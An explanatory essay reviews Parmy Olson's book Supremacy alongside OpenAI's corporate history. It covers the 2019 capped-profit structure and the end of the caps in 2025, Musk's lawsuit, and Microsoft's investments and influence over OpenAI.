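# Parmy Olson on OpenAI's capped-profit company and its partnership with Microsoft

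## Olson's book and OpenAI before 2019

*Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT, and the Race That Will Change the World* (2024) is a book by Parmy Olson about the rivalry between two artificial intelligence companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, and how each came to depend on a much larger company. Olson is a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion who earlier covered technology for Forbes and the Wall Street Journal. The book won the Financial Times and Schroders award for the best business book of the year, according to The Bookseller's *Olson wins Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year* (2024).

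OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit charity. Its aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit arm, the capped-profit company, whose investors could earn only up to a set multiple of their investment (100 times for the first investors). Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. In October 2025 the arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, with no limit on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. Olson's book covers this history up to early 2024. In the thirteenth chapter, *Hello, ChatGPT* (2024), she writes that OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity "had shifted toward serving the interests of Microsoft".

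### The argument

Olson builds her argument around the lives of Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Altman, who ran the start-up programme Y Combinator, co-founded OpenAI. Hassabis, a London chess prodigy and game designer with a doctorate in neuroscience, co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Both men wanted to build AGI and, according to Olson, both wanted it to benefit other people. In *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, her summary of the book, Olson writes that Altman hoped for trillions of dollars of new wealth and Hassabis for cures and scientific discoveries. Neither trusted a profit-seeking technology company with AGI, so each tried to decide in advance who would control it. Altman and his co-founders chose a charity without shareholders, while Hassabis and his partners wanted an ethics board with legal power over any AGI that DeepMind built.

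An AI laboratory is expensive to run. It needs compute, the computing power to train and run its models, which it usually rents from a cloud company (in OpenAI's case from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service). It also needs engineers whom richer firms are trying to hire away. In a passage that the magazine Outlook Business printed as *Book Extract*, Olson writes that once Google owned DeepMind, Hassabis used to email OpenAI's leaders to remind them that he could outbid them for talent, and that OpenAI's managers showed the emails to recruits as proof that he was worried. Neither a charity nor a start-up could keep up with such costs for long, so DeepMind sold itself to Google and OpenAI went into partnership with Microsoft.

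Olson told Justin Hendrix of Tech Policy Press, in *The Race for AI Supremacy* (2024), that the big companies optimise for profit and growth, and that the two founders had to let their humanitarian aims fade into the background to keep building AGI. She calls this mission drift, in which commercial aims gradually replace an organisation's founding purpose. She had seen it before at WhatsApp, the messaging service whose $19 billion sale to Facebook she covered at Forbes.

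She also told Hendrix that she would have called the book *Governance* if she had thought anyone would buy it. Her favourite image is the "gravitational pull" of the technology giants, and she said that she saw no "real Machiavellian intent" in either man. When Hendrix asked whether the two labs could have kept their original vision, she answered that, in the world as it is, the outcome was perhaps always inevitable. Andrew Hill, who organises the Financial Times prize, read the book the same way. In Five Books' *Books by Parmy Olson*, he describes founders whom corporate interests "corralled".

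On this reading, a more scrupulous man in Altman's position would have ended up in much the same place. Olson does not always write as if she believed that. In her summary, Altman "soon u-turned on his founding principles" and the ethics boards "turned out to be a whitewash". In the book's closing lines, which Kirkus Reviews' *Supremacy* (2024) quotes, she places both men among innovators who "tweaked their ideals to stay in a race and build power". That describes a choice. Establishing one would require showing that OpenAI had an affordable way of pursuing its aim and passed it over, whereas establishing a gravitational pull would require showing that it had no such way.

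Olson draws a parallel between OpenAI and DeepMind. DeepMind's founders turned down $800 million from Facebook, she said on the podcast Keen On America, because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept their ethics board. They took $650 million from Google, which agreed to the board, but it was never set up. They then spent years trying to leave Google. They planned to make DeepMind a "global interest corporation", something like a UN agency, and approached Barack Obama and Al Gore about sitting on its board. Google signed a term sheet promising $15 billion over ten years, then called off the plan during the pandemic. The two cases are only loosely similar, because Google owned DeepMind and could refuse to let it go, while Microsoft has never owned OpenAI's nonprofit. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, told Olson that in hindsight what happened "may be better" than independence.

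### Olson's sources, and a reviewer's objection

Olson reported most of the DeepMind story herself. At the Wall Street Journal she was the first to report DeepMind's secret plan to leave Google, and she learned of the term sheet while researching the book. For OpenAI she combines interviews with other people's journalism, and she lists her sources by chapter at the back. The list for *Hello, ChatGPT* has 17 items, including four New York Times articles, pieces from The Atlantic, Wired and The Information, company blog posts and a few podcasts. She does not tie these to particular sentences, so readers have to infer from her phrasing where a claim comes from. When she writes in the present tense that someone "says" or "remembers" something, that person was usually talking to her.

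Olson names some of these people, such as Soma Somasegar, a former Microsoft executive who is friendly with its chief executive, Satya Nadella, but many are anonymous. She attributes the detail that about a dozen people built ChatGPT to "a person close to OpenAI." Her account of Nadella's anger at his own researchers, whom OpenAI's much smaller staff had overtaken, is second-hand. It relies on press reports and on AI researchers who had heard about his remarks. Such sources can reveal a good deal about the mood in a company, but less about why its leaders made their decisions. The best evidence of the reasons behind OpenAI's decisions came out after the book. The company published its founders' emails about money in December 2024, three months after the book, and pages of its president's private notes in January 2026.

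Reviews were mostly favourable. Michael Hiltzik, business columnist of the Los Angeles Times, was the main dissenter, in *A new book chronicles the battle over AI* (2024). He called Olson a skilful biographer and admired her for chronicling a business battle still under way, but thought she accepted too much of the industry's claim to be changing the world. She seemed to him "overly captivated by the potential of AI" and gave little attention to seventy years of failed predictions. He saw no evidence that the machines of 2024 were intelligent in any reasonable sense, found their prose generic, and left open whether they would change the world or "fizzle out" as other fashions in technology had. He granted that Olson knew the objections. She reports that some researchers describe language models as "autocomplete on steroids", but in his view she doesn't seriously address such doubts until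 about halfway through the book.

Andrew Keen, the host of Keen On America, described the Los Angeles Times review to Olson as a complaint that she had neglected ethics. She replied that the middle of the book deals with AI ethics at length and that the last quarter is "almost like a polemic" against the way companies design these systems. That is true of the book, but it does not answer Hiltzik's point about hype.

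Events have since answered most of it. AI did not fizzle out, and it can no longer fairly be described as a machine that only writes greeting-card verse. Within weeks of publication, Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper won a share of the Nobel Prize in chemistry for their work on AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Olson had written that a major discovery using the system "remains elusive", so she had been too sceptical on this point at least. In August 2026, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described rapid advances in the leading models over the preceding months. Hassabis, who was moving from chief executive to chairman, told staff that he felt AGI was "close at hand".

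Hiltzik's suspicion of motives has held up better. He thought that Altman and Elon Musk talked about the end of civilisation partly to distract people from nearer harms, such as copyright infringement and invented answers. People can be right about a technology's power and still not be trustworthy with it. Olson ends her book with the same question of trust. Progress since 2024 has made it more pressing, because it would hardly matter who controlled AI if it were a fad.

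### OpenAI from 2015 to 2018

OpenAI's founders announced the organization on 11 December 2015. In *Introducing OpenAI* (2015) they promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said they would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. They would encourage their researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. Altman and Musk were co-chairs, Greg Brockman was chief technology officer and Ilya Sutskever led the research. The backers, who included Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business, had committed $1 billion, though OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

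Most of the pledged money never arrived. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), the company said the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* uses tax filings to give a total of $133.2 million through 2021, about 13 per cent of the pledge. But the pledge was partly for show. Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to name a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and said he would cover whatever others did not provide. The founders did reasonably well against their original plan, but they had since come to expect AGI to cost more.

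The emails that OpenAI released in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024) show the change. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that the field lacked key ideas, that ideas came from talented people, and that huge clusters of machines were worth having but "play a less important role". By June 2017 he attributed 95 per cent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. His view changed because researchers had learned to join hundreds of processors together on one experiment. Before that, a large cluster had been useful mainly for running many small experiments at once, so a university group with a few machines could still compete with Google on any single one. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger as a result of the new methods.

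A month later he set out what this meant for the budget. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had about 100,000. The new chips would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the following year. After that, hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, although he had "reason to believe" that less than $10 billion of hardware would eventually be enough for AGI.

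A well-supported charity could raise $18 million, but the founders knew it could not raise $10 billion. The case for outside capital therefore rested on a forecast and on the first condition on Sutskever's list, that OpenAI must have the best AI results each year. OpenAI could have kept studying AI and its dangers on donations if it had given up this condition, but keeping it would eventually require money on Google's scale. Olson's gravity metaphor fairly describes what happened to OpenAI after its leaders decided to stay in front, but it does not explain why they made that decision.

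Musk had agreed by the summer of 2017 that a for-profit company was the next step. According to OpenAI, he then asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive, and the others refused in September. He stopped his quarterly donations that year. Altman testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that this left them running it "on a shoestring", as The Verge reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*. Hoffman stepped in to cover salaries. Musk next proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company. When the others refused this too, he left in February 2018, telling them that their chance of success was zero.

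Nearly all of these documents are public because OpenAI, as the defendant, chose to publish them, which is a reason to read them with caution. Musk's lawyers have quoted some of the same notes to argue that his co-founders hid their plans from him. In a November 2017 entry, which OpenAI reproduces in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman wrote that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and converted three months later, "then it was a lie". OpenAI replies that they never said this and that Musk knew what they preferred.

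The two sides hardly differ about the money. According to Brockman's notes, Musk warned that donors would "run to the hills" if they saw a $10 billion target. For a few weeks in January 2018 the founders, including Musk, favoured raising that sum by selling a new cryptocurrency, before both sides lost interest in the idea. Brockman had estimated that the nonprofit would need at most $150 million for 2018. It set out to raise $100 million and got slightly less than $50 million. In December, ten months after leaving, Musk wrote to his former colleagues that even several hundred million would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

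## The capped-profit company of 2019

On 11 March 2019, thirteen months after Musk left, OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, OpenAI LP. OpenAI knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise the billions of dollars it expected to need and still serve its mission, so it designed its own (OpenAI, 2019). The new company employed about 100 people, most of OpenAI's staff.

### How the cap worked

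OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share the profits without managing it. The nonprofit was the general partner, so its board controlled the company. Investors and employees were the limited partners. Each agreed in advance to a cap on their total returns, and anything their stake earned beyond the cap belonged to the nonprofit. For first-round investors, including Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, the cap was 100 times the sum invested.

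TechCrunch gave the example of an investor who put in $10 million, for whom the cap would take effect at $1 billion. If that stake earned $5 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit the other $4 billion. If it earned only $800 million, the investor would keep all of it. In general, an investor who put in *I* dollars under a cap of *m* times, and whose stake earned *E*, would receive the smaller of *E* and *m* × *I*, and the nonprofit would receive any remainder.

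A first-round cap therefore made no difference unless OpenAI became one of the best investments in history. TechCrunch reported fears that the company would end up no different from other AI start-ups. OpenAI answered that AGI would be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would still go to humanity at large (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). Both points are sound, since the cap was irrelevant to an ordinary success but the founders had set OpenAI up with an extraordinary one in mind.

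The cap of 100 times applied to first-round investors, though people often write as if it applied to everyone. OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected lower multiples in later rounds, and it negotiated them investor by investor. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Microsoft was not in the first round, and OpenAI declined to tell Kahn what Microsoft's cap was. The multiple mattered more for these later investors because they put in so much more. An investor who put in $1 billion could take $100 billion under a cap of 100 times, but only $9 billion under a cap of nine times.

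The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had changed its rules so that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap doubles in a little under four years (1.2⁴ is about 2.07), and a cap of 100 times reaches about 620 times after ten years. In the example above, four years of increases would raise the investor's part of the $5 billion from $1 billion to about $2.1 billion and cut the nonprofit's from $4 billion to about $2.9 billion. The rule had little time to operate because OpenAI abolished the caps in October 2025. But OpenAI had begun to loosen them more than a year before it announced that it would give them up.

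### Legal control and practical power

In her book, Olson calls the arrangement "a byzantine mishmash of the non-profit and corporate worlds" (quoted in a review that the blogger alibazdar (2024) reposted as *AI, ChatGPT, and the Race That Will Change the World*). The description is fair, and OpenAI itself later called the structure "complex". Olson's own summary of the book says that Altman "turned OpenAI into a for-profit company", which is wrong as a description of OpenAI's legal structure in 2019.

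The company's first duty was to OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. Investors and employees signed papers, with a large purple warning box at the top, accepting that this duty came first even if it cost them their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts to investors. In March 2019, three of the board's eight members (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) were employees. Vox Media reported that Altman later assured Congress he held no equity.

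Olson has also put the point more carefully, telling Hendrix that OpenAI had restructured over time "to become more of a for-profit entity". This can be true even though the nonprofit kept legal control, if practical power had moved elsewhere, and there is some evidence that it had. Most of the staff now worked for the company and could hold a stake in its growth, so a board that wanted to slow the company down would have to act against the financial interests of the people it most needed to keep.

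OpenAI's plans for making money also changed quickly. In March 2019 it said it was focusing "exclusively" on new technology rather than commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built safe AGI. By July it had agreed to license some of its technology through Microsoft. Brockman told Kahn that this did not contradict the mission, because OpenAI could refuse to license anything if doing so would harm the mission. OpenAI did have the legal right to refuse, but the licences were meant to fund its research, so each refusal would have left it with less money for that work.

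The board used its full legal power in November 2023 when it dismissed Altman, but it reversed the decision within days under pressure from Microsoft and the staff. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* takes the episode as a sign that OpenAI "may already have drifted substantially from its initial commitments despite its novel structure", which is the most defensible form of Olson's argument.

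OpenAI replies that a pure nonprofit could not have raised enough. Its fundraising before 2019 supports this, and Kahn gives two reasons why donations bought less at OpenAI than the same money would have bought at Google. Many corporate laboratories belong to companies with large cloud businesses, so they do not pay market rates for computing. Leading researchers were also very expensive, and OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016. A charity has no shares to offer them, but the capped-profit company could offer something close to a start-up's equity.

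These are good reasons to have investors, but they do not show that OpenAI had to offer unlimited returns or end the nonprofit's control, both of which it wanted to do from 2024.

### The end of the caps

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the company into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold only a minority stake. OpenAI said the change would help it attract billions of dollars of investment, according to ProMarket (2025). The nonprofit would have hired its own staff and run charitable programmes in health care, education and science. Olson's short description would have become accurate if the plan had gone through.

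Former employees, Nobel laureates and civil society groups objected to the plan. In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, opponents argued that the founders, believing a commercial owner of AGI would harm the public, had given the charity a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. They also quoted Brockman, who had once said that the mission was for AGI to go well and that OpenAI did not have to be the one to build it. The quotation is awkward for OpenAI because its case for more capital assumes that it must stay ahead of other developers.

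The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could each have blocked the plan. After talks with them, OpenAI (2025) announced on 5 May that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to employees published with the announcement, Altman wrote that OpenAI would also replace the capped-profit structure with ordinary stock. He explained that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in "a world of many great AGI companies".

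In *OpenAI Can't Have It Both Ways With the Money*, a column that Advisor Perspectives (2025) reprinted in full, Olson (2025) wrote that investors might be cheering the announcement the most, since a "normal capital structure" almost certainly meant unlimited returns. Many people took the announcement as a victory for the nonprofit. She pointed out that venture investors depend on rare, enormous wins, such as the $8 million stake in Snap that grew 250-fold to $2 billion, and that at a valuation of $300 billion some of OpenAI's earliest backers might already be near the cap on their returns. She did not object to a company maximising its profits, but found it distasteful to do so "under the guise of being a nonprofit organization". She thought Musk might be acting out of hubris but was right that OpenAI had left its original mission, first by creating the capped-profit company and then by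 lifting the cap. She expected pressure from investors to make OpenAI release its systems faster and with less caution.

The final terms showed five months later that she was right about the stock. She was less exact about the cap, which she treated as 100 times for every investor. For example, she doubted that the Japanese investor SoftBank could make 100 times its $30 billion, or $3 trillion, but nothing suggests that SoftBank's terms had the same limit as those of 2019.

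Altman's reason for dropping the caps is hard to accept as it stands. If competition between many laboratories keeps any one of them from earning a very large return, the caps never take effect and cost investors nothing. Removing them was worth a fight only if investors saw a real chance of reaching them, as the newsletter Obsolete argued in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

The need for money is a better explanation. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because of its nonprofit governance. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, disagreed, arguing that a cap of 100 times "does not really constrain its ability to raise funds". But some of the money OpenAI had raised by then came with conditions. SoftBank could cut its investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company.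 The newsletter Obsolete asked in *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* whether OpenAI would now owe investors $26.6 billion, and later reported that they had waived repayment in return for the end of the caps. By 2025, then, investors had the kind of hold over OpenAI that Olson describes, though OpenAI had given it to them by agreeing to their terms.

### What the nonprofit lost and gained

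OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake then worth $130 billion, about 26 per cent of the new public benefit corporation. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors hold the rest. The two attorneys general agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts as 20 concessions. The group, which includes former OpenAI employee Page Hedley, thinks the result goes against the charity's mission but is much better than the December 2024 plan.

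The nonprofit lost its general control of the business. Under the 2019 rules, the mission came before profit in every decision. Now it comes first only in decisions about safety and security. In those decisions, the company's directors may not consider shareholders' interests, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On everything else, such as lobbying, the directors can weigh the mission against shareholders' returns. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors. It can also remove them, but shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. OpenAI has also dropped its promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI once it existed.

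Whether the nonprofit lost money depends on how well OpenAI does. Its direct stake in the old company was about 2 per cent, according to press reports from 2023, plus everything above the caps. OpenAI has never disclosed all the caps, but the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine estimated that they allowed investors about $272 billion in total, a figure that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) cites in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. On that estimate, if OpenAI yields $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have had about $728 billion under the caps and now gets $260 billion from a 26 per cent stake. The nonprofit is better off now if OpenAI yields less than about $370 billion, and much worse off if it yields far more. If the caps added up to more than Levine thought, as they might after the later funding rounds and the annual increases, the break-even point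 would be higher.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to extra shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The warrant makes up for only part of the loss. If the company were worth $5 trillion, the shares could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a report that Obsolete cites, whereas the caps would have left the nonprofit with more than $4 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a financial reason to prefer speed when the public might need caution.

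The nonprofit gave up this distant fortune in return for very large assets now. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with about $167 billion in assets, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares. It is now the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. The figures come from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained and Slashdot summarised in *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

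It has given away little of this so far. Its grants in 2025 came to about $41 million, or one dollar for every $4,000 of its assets at the end of the year. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation in California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money" for an organisation with OpenAI's resources. Its giving has since sped up. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reported that the foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments in the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million of that. The foundation has promised $25 billion altogether, for health research and for protection against the risks of AI. Nearly all its wealth is OpenAI stock, so whether it can keep that promise depends on the company's commercial success.

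Critics object most to the overlap between the two boards. When the restructuring took effect, the boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the nonprofit's board. The attorneys general required the nonprofit to add, within a year, a second director who doesn't sit on the company's board. Before 2025, a single board with a duty to the mission ran the charity and, through it, the company. Now nearly the same people must serve the mission as nonprofit directors and take account of shareholders as company directors. If they come to think mainly as company directors, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss them means very little, because they would be dismissing themselves. Todor Markov, another former employee, told Obsolete that the overlap matters somewhat less than it seems, because the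 directors' legal duty to the mission gives the attorneys general a way to intervene.

Olson's account has moved in this direction. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (April 2026), Olson wrote that a nonprofit board still controlled OpenAI, but that its new members were pressing the company harder to deliver returns to investors. This is more accurate than saying that Altman turned OpenAI into a for-profit company. It is also a more serious charge, because legal safeguards are of little use if the people who enforce them want what the investors want.

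### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. He told the court that Altman "stole a charity" by creating a for-profit arm that became "the main thing" at OpenAI, as WNYC reported in *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. His lawyers argued, much as Olson does, that after 2019 the defendants had treated the nonprofit as a "shell" and moved its employees and intellectual property into the company. Musk wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, and the for-profit company dismantled.

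OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had known about and supported the idea of a for-profit arm, which emails from 2017 largely confirm, and that he turned against it after failing to get control. They said he had attached no conditions to the $38 million he gave, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. They also called the suit an attempt to damage a competitor, since Musk had started his own AI company, xAI, a year and a half before filing it.

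Timing, rather than any of these arguments, decided the case. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims. The limit was three years, and the jurors evidently believed that Musk had known of the alleged conduct for longer than that. Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that they did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. The verdict therefore does not vindicate the restructuring or refute Olson. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, announced an appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that it would be difficult to win, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and the jury had "a substantial amount of evidence" for its answer.

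## Microsoft's investments and OpenAI's dependence

The caps limited how much money an investor could take out of OpenAI, but investors could also ask for other things. Microsoft invested about $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, and in return it got cloud business, licences and a say in OpenAI's largest decisions. In "Bound to Big Tech", her chapter on how the partnership began, Olson traces it to a stairwell at the annual Sun Valley conference, where Altman told Nadella about his plans. She writes that Nadella "was struck by how big Altman wanted to go", a line quoted in the review that alibazdar reposted.

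According to the reviewer, the two men agreed on a partnership rather than a purchase. Altman kept the independence he wanted, and Microsoft did not even get a board seat. This was partly Microsoft's own choice. Brockman told Kahn in 2019 that the company was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not yet taken it.

### Before the first billion

OpenAI and Microsoft had been dealing with each other for three years before Microsoft invested, GeekWire found from more than 200 court documents in Musk's lawsuit. In 2016 OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud, where it got $50 million of computing for $10 million. Altman then negotiated what he called a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft, spread over three years, and OpenAI moved to Azure. In 2017 OpenAI wanted far more computing to train a system that could beat the best human players of the video game Dota 2. A Microsoft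 cloud executive told Nadella that the cost made this a "non-starter", so OpenAI took the project to Google.

By early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was complaining that OpenAI treated his company "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", which a customer can do only while it has other suppliers. Scott also worried that OpenAI would return to Amazon and criticize Azure. When he heard in March that OpenAI planned a commercial arm, he wondered in an email whether its big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Musk's lawyers later used the email to argue that Microsoft had known OpenAI was abandoning its mission. The court dismissed that claim with the rest of his suit.

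Scott changed his mind because he feared Google. In June 2019 he told Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had compared Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's and become "very, very worried". Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, but Nadella and Scott decided to back OpenAI because they thought its work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives.

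### The deals, 2019 to 2023

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option to add a second billion. Microsoft (2019) announced that OpenAI had agreed to move its services to Azure and to build new supercomputing technology there with Microsoft. Azure became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Microsoft became its "preferred partner" for selling pre-AGI technology. OpenAI (2019) explained that the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so it planned to pay for its research through licensing instead.

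Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in an email quoted by GeekWire that if OpenAI succeeded, most of the profit would come from Azure rather than from the shares. She also doubted that the cap on Microsoft's return was "terribly constraining", noting that it was larger than 90 per cent of public companies.

Eleven months after that announcement, OpenAI released its first commercial product, an API that let other companies' software use OpenAI's models. In September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it had exclusively licensed GPT-3, the language model behind the API. The licence allowed Microsoft to use the model in its own products and services, but OpenAI (2020) continued to offer GPT-3 to everyone else through the API. Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". At a meeting the next month, Nadella told his executives that they should give some thought to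 Musk's view.

The next investment, of up to $2 billion, closed in March 2021, but the companies did not disclose it until January 2023. During the negotiations, Altman wrote to Microsoft that he was happy to "move significantly from the term sheet" and that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". People flatter investors when negotiating, so the email is weaker evidence than what OpenAI did afterwards. Mira Murati, who then ran OpenAI's partnerships, wrote in her notes that the goal people cited most inside the company in 2022 was $100 million of revenue. She testified that Altman had told her reaching this figure was important to keep Microsoft's investment coming. OpenAI expanded its sales effort in response, changing its focus to get more money from Microsoft, although it had taken the company's money three years earlier to avoid such a change.

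The largest deal came in January 2023. The companies called it a "multibillion dollar" investment, and press reports put it at $10 billion. Azure remained the exclusive cloud for all of OpenAI's research, products and API services, and Microsoft (2023) said it would use OpenAI's models across its consumer and business software. In return, OpenAI got more supercomputers for what it still called its "independent research" (OpenAI, 2023). People familiar with the deal told Fortune (2023) that much of the investment would come as Azure computing, and that Microsoft would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until its repayments reached its cap.

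A memo to Microsoft's board that month projected a return of $92 billion on its total investment of $13 billion. Nadella confirmed the figures at the 2026 trial but said the return could just as easily have been zero.

### One company in three roles

Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor, its only cloud supplier and one of the main sellers of its technology. Most start-ups have different companies in these roles and can replace one without affecting the others. OpenAI had promised all of its work to Azure, so it could not rent machines from Google or Amazon if it ran short. It also could not easily bring in other investors to reduce Microsoft's influence, because the 2019 agreement restricted its ability to raise capital, according to Fortune (2025). Much of the money Microsoft invested came back to it as payment for computing, and customers could buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft instead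 of from OpenAI.

The shortage became acute after ChatGPT appeared. Early in 2023 Altman texted Nadella that OpenAI had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. In the same weeks Nadella asked when OpenAI would start charging for the chatbot. Altman already wanted to charge because he was out of capacity, and he asked whether Nadella had "any preference" about the date. Nadella replied that sooner was best. GeekWire describes this as Microsoft pushing OpenAI to make money, which is stronger than what the messages show.

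Olson's best example of research meeting Microsoft's needs is GitHub Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code as a programmer types. Microsoft owns GitHub, where programmers store and share their code. OpenAI trained a model called Codex on that code, and Microsoft built Copilot on the model. In *Hello, ChatGPT*, Olson describes Soma Somasegar's visit to Nadella in February 2022, when Copilot was available only as a preview. Nadella told him that Copilot was already writing up to 20 per cent of some programmers' code. Somasegar had never seen him so animated. Afterwards Nadella and Scott pressed teams across Microsoft to use OpenAI's models wherever they could. One senior scientist told Olson that Nadella had ordered his own researchers to stop building large models of that kind.

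Copilot suited Microsoft very well, but OpenAI does not appear to have given up anything for it. Aravind Srinivas, an entrepreneur who had worked at both Google and OpenAI, told Olson that models trained on code became much better at reasoning, because programming requires thinking step by step. Olson agrees, writing that the work was "making its models smarter too". A laboratory that wanted only to build AGI would have had good reason to train on code anyway. Because the two companies' interests coincided so closely on Copilot, only cases where they conflicted can show whose came first.

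### How much control Microsoft had

The first serious conflict came before Microsoft had paid anything. OpenAI's Charter promised that if another project with similar values and a concern for safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Dario Amodei, one of OpenAI's research leaders, listed keeping this promise as his top safety demand, and Altman agreed to it. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. He confronted Altman, who denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and made a colleague confirm it. Altman told the New Yorker that he does not remember this. The account comes from the magazine's profile of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which thezvi quotes at length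 in *OpenAI #16*.

Court documents have since shown that the provision existed. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, described by GeekWire, lists mergers among the "Major Decisions" that needed the limited partners' approval, along with dissolution, payouts and changes of structure. The partners' votes depended on how much they had contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent. Amodei's "eighty per cent" is an exaggeration, since OpenAI could still have stopped competing and helped a rival without merging with it. But a merger would have been the most complete way to keep the promise, and it now needed the consent of a company with a billion dollars at stake in OpenAI's own success.

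The second conflict was the dismissal of Altman. On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's directors, Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, removed him as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They did not consult Microsoft. Murati, whom they had chosen as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard. The directors could not have done this if Microsoft had controlled OpenAI in any ordinary sense.

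Microsoft's power became visible over the next four days. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him, and on Sunday night Nadella publicly offered the jobs. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they would lose by leaving. In *The OpenAI meltdown shows that when nonprofits and for-profits clash*, Aspan (2023) quotes Matt Levine, who wrote that the board had every legal right to keep running OpenAI, but that there would be little point in controlling it if everyone had left for Microsoft. By Tuesday night Altman was back, with a mostly new board.

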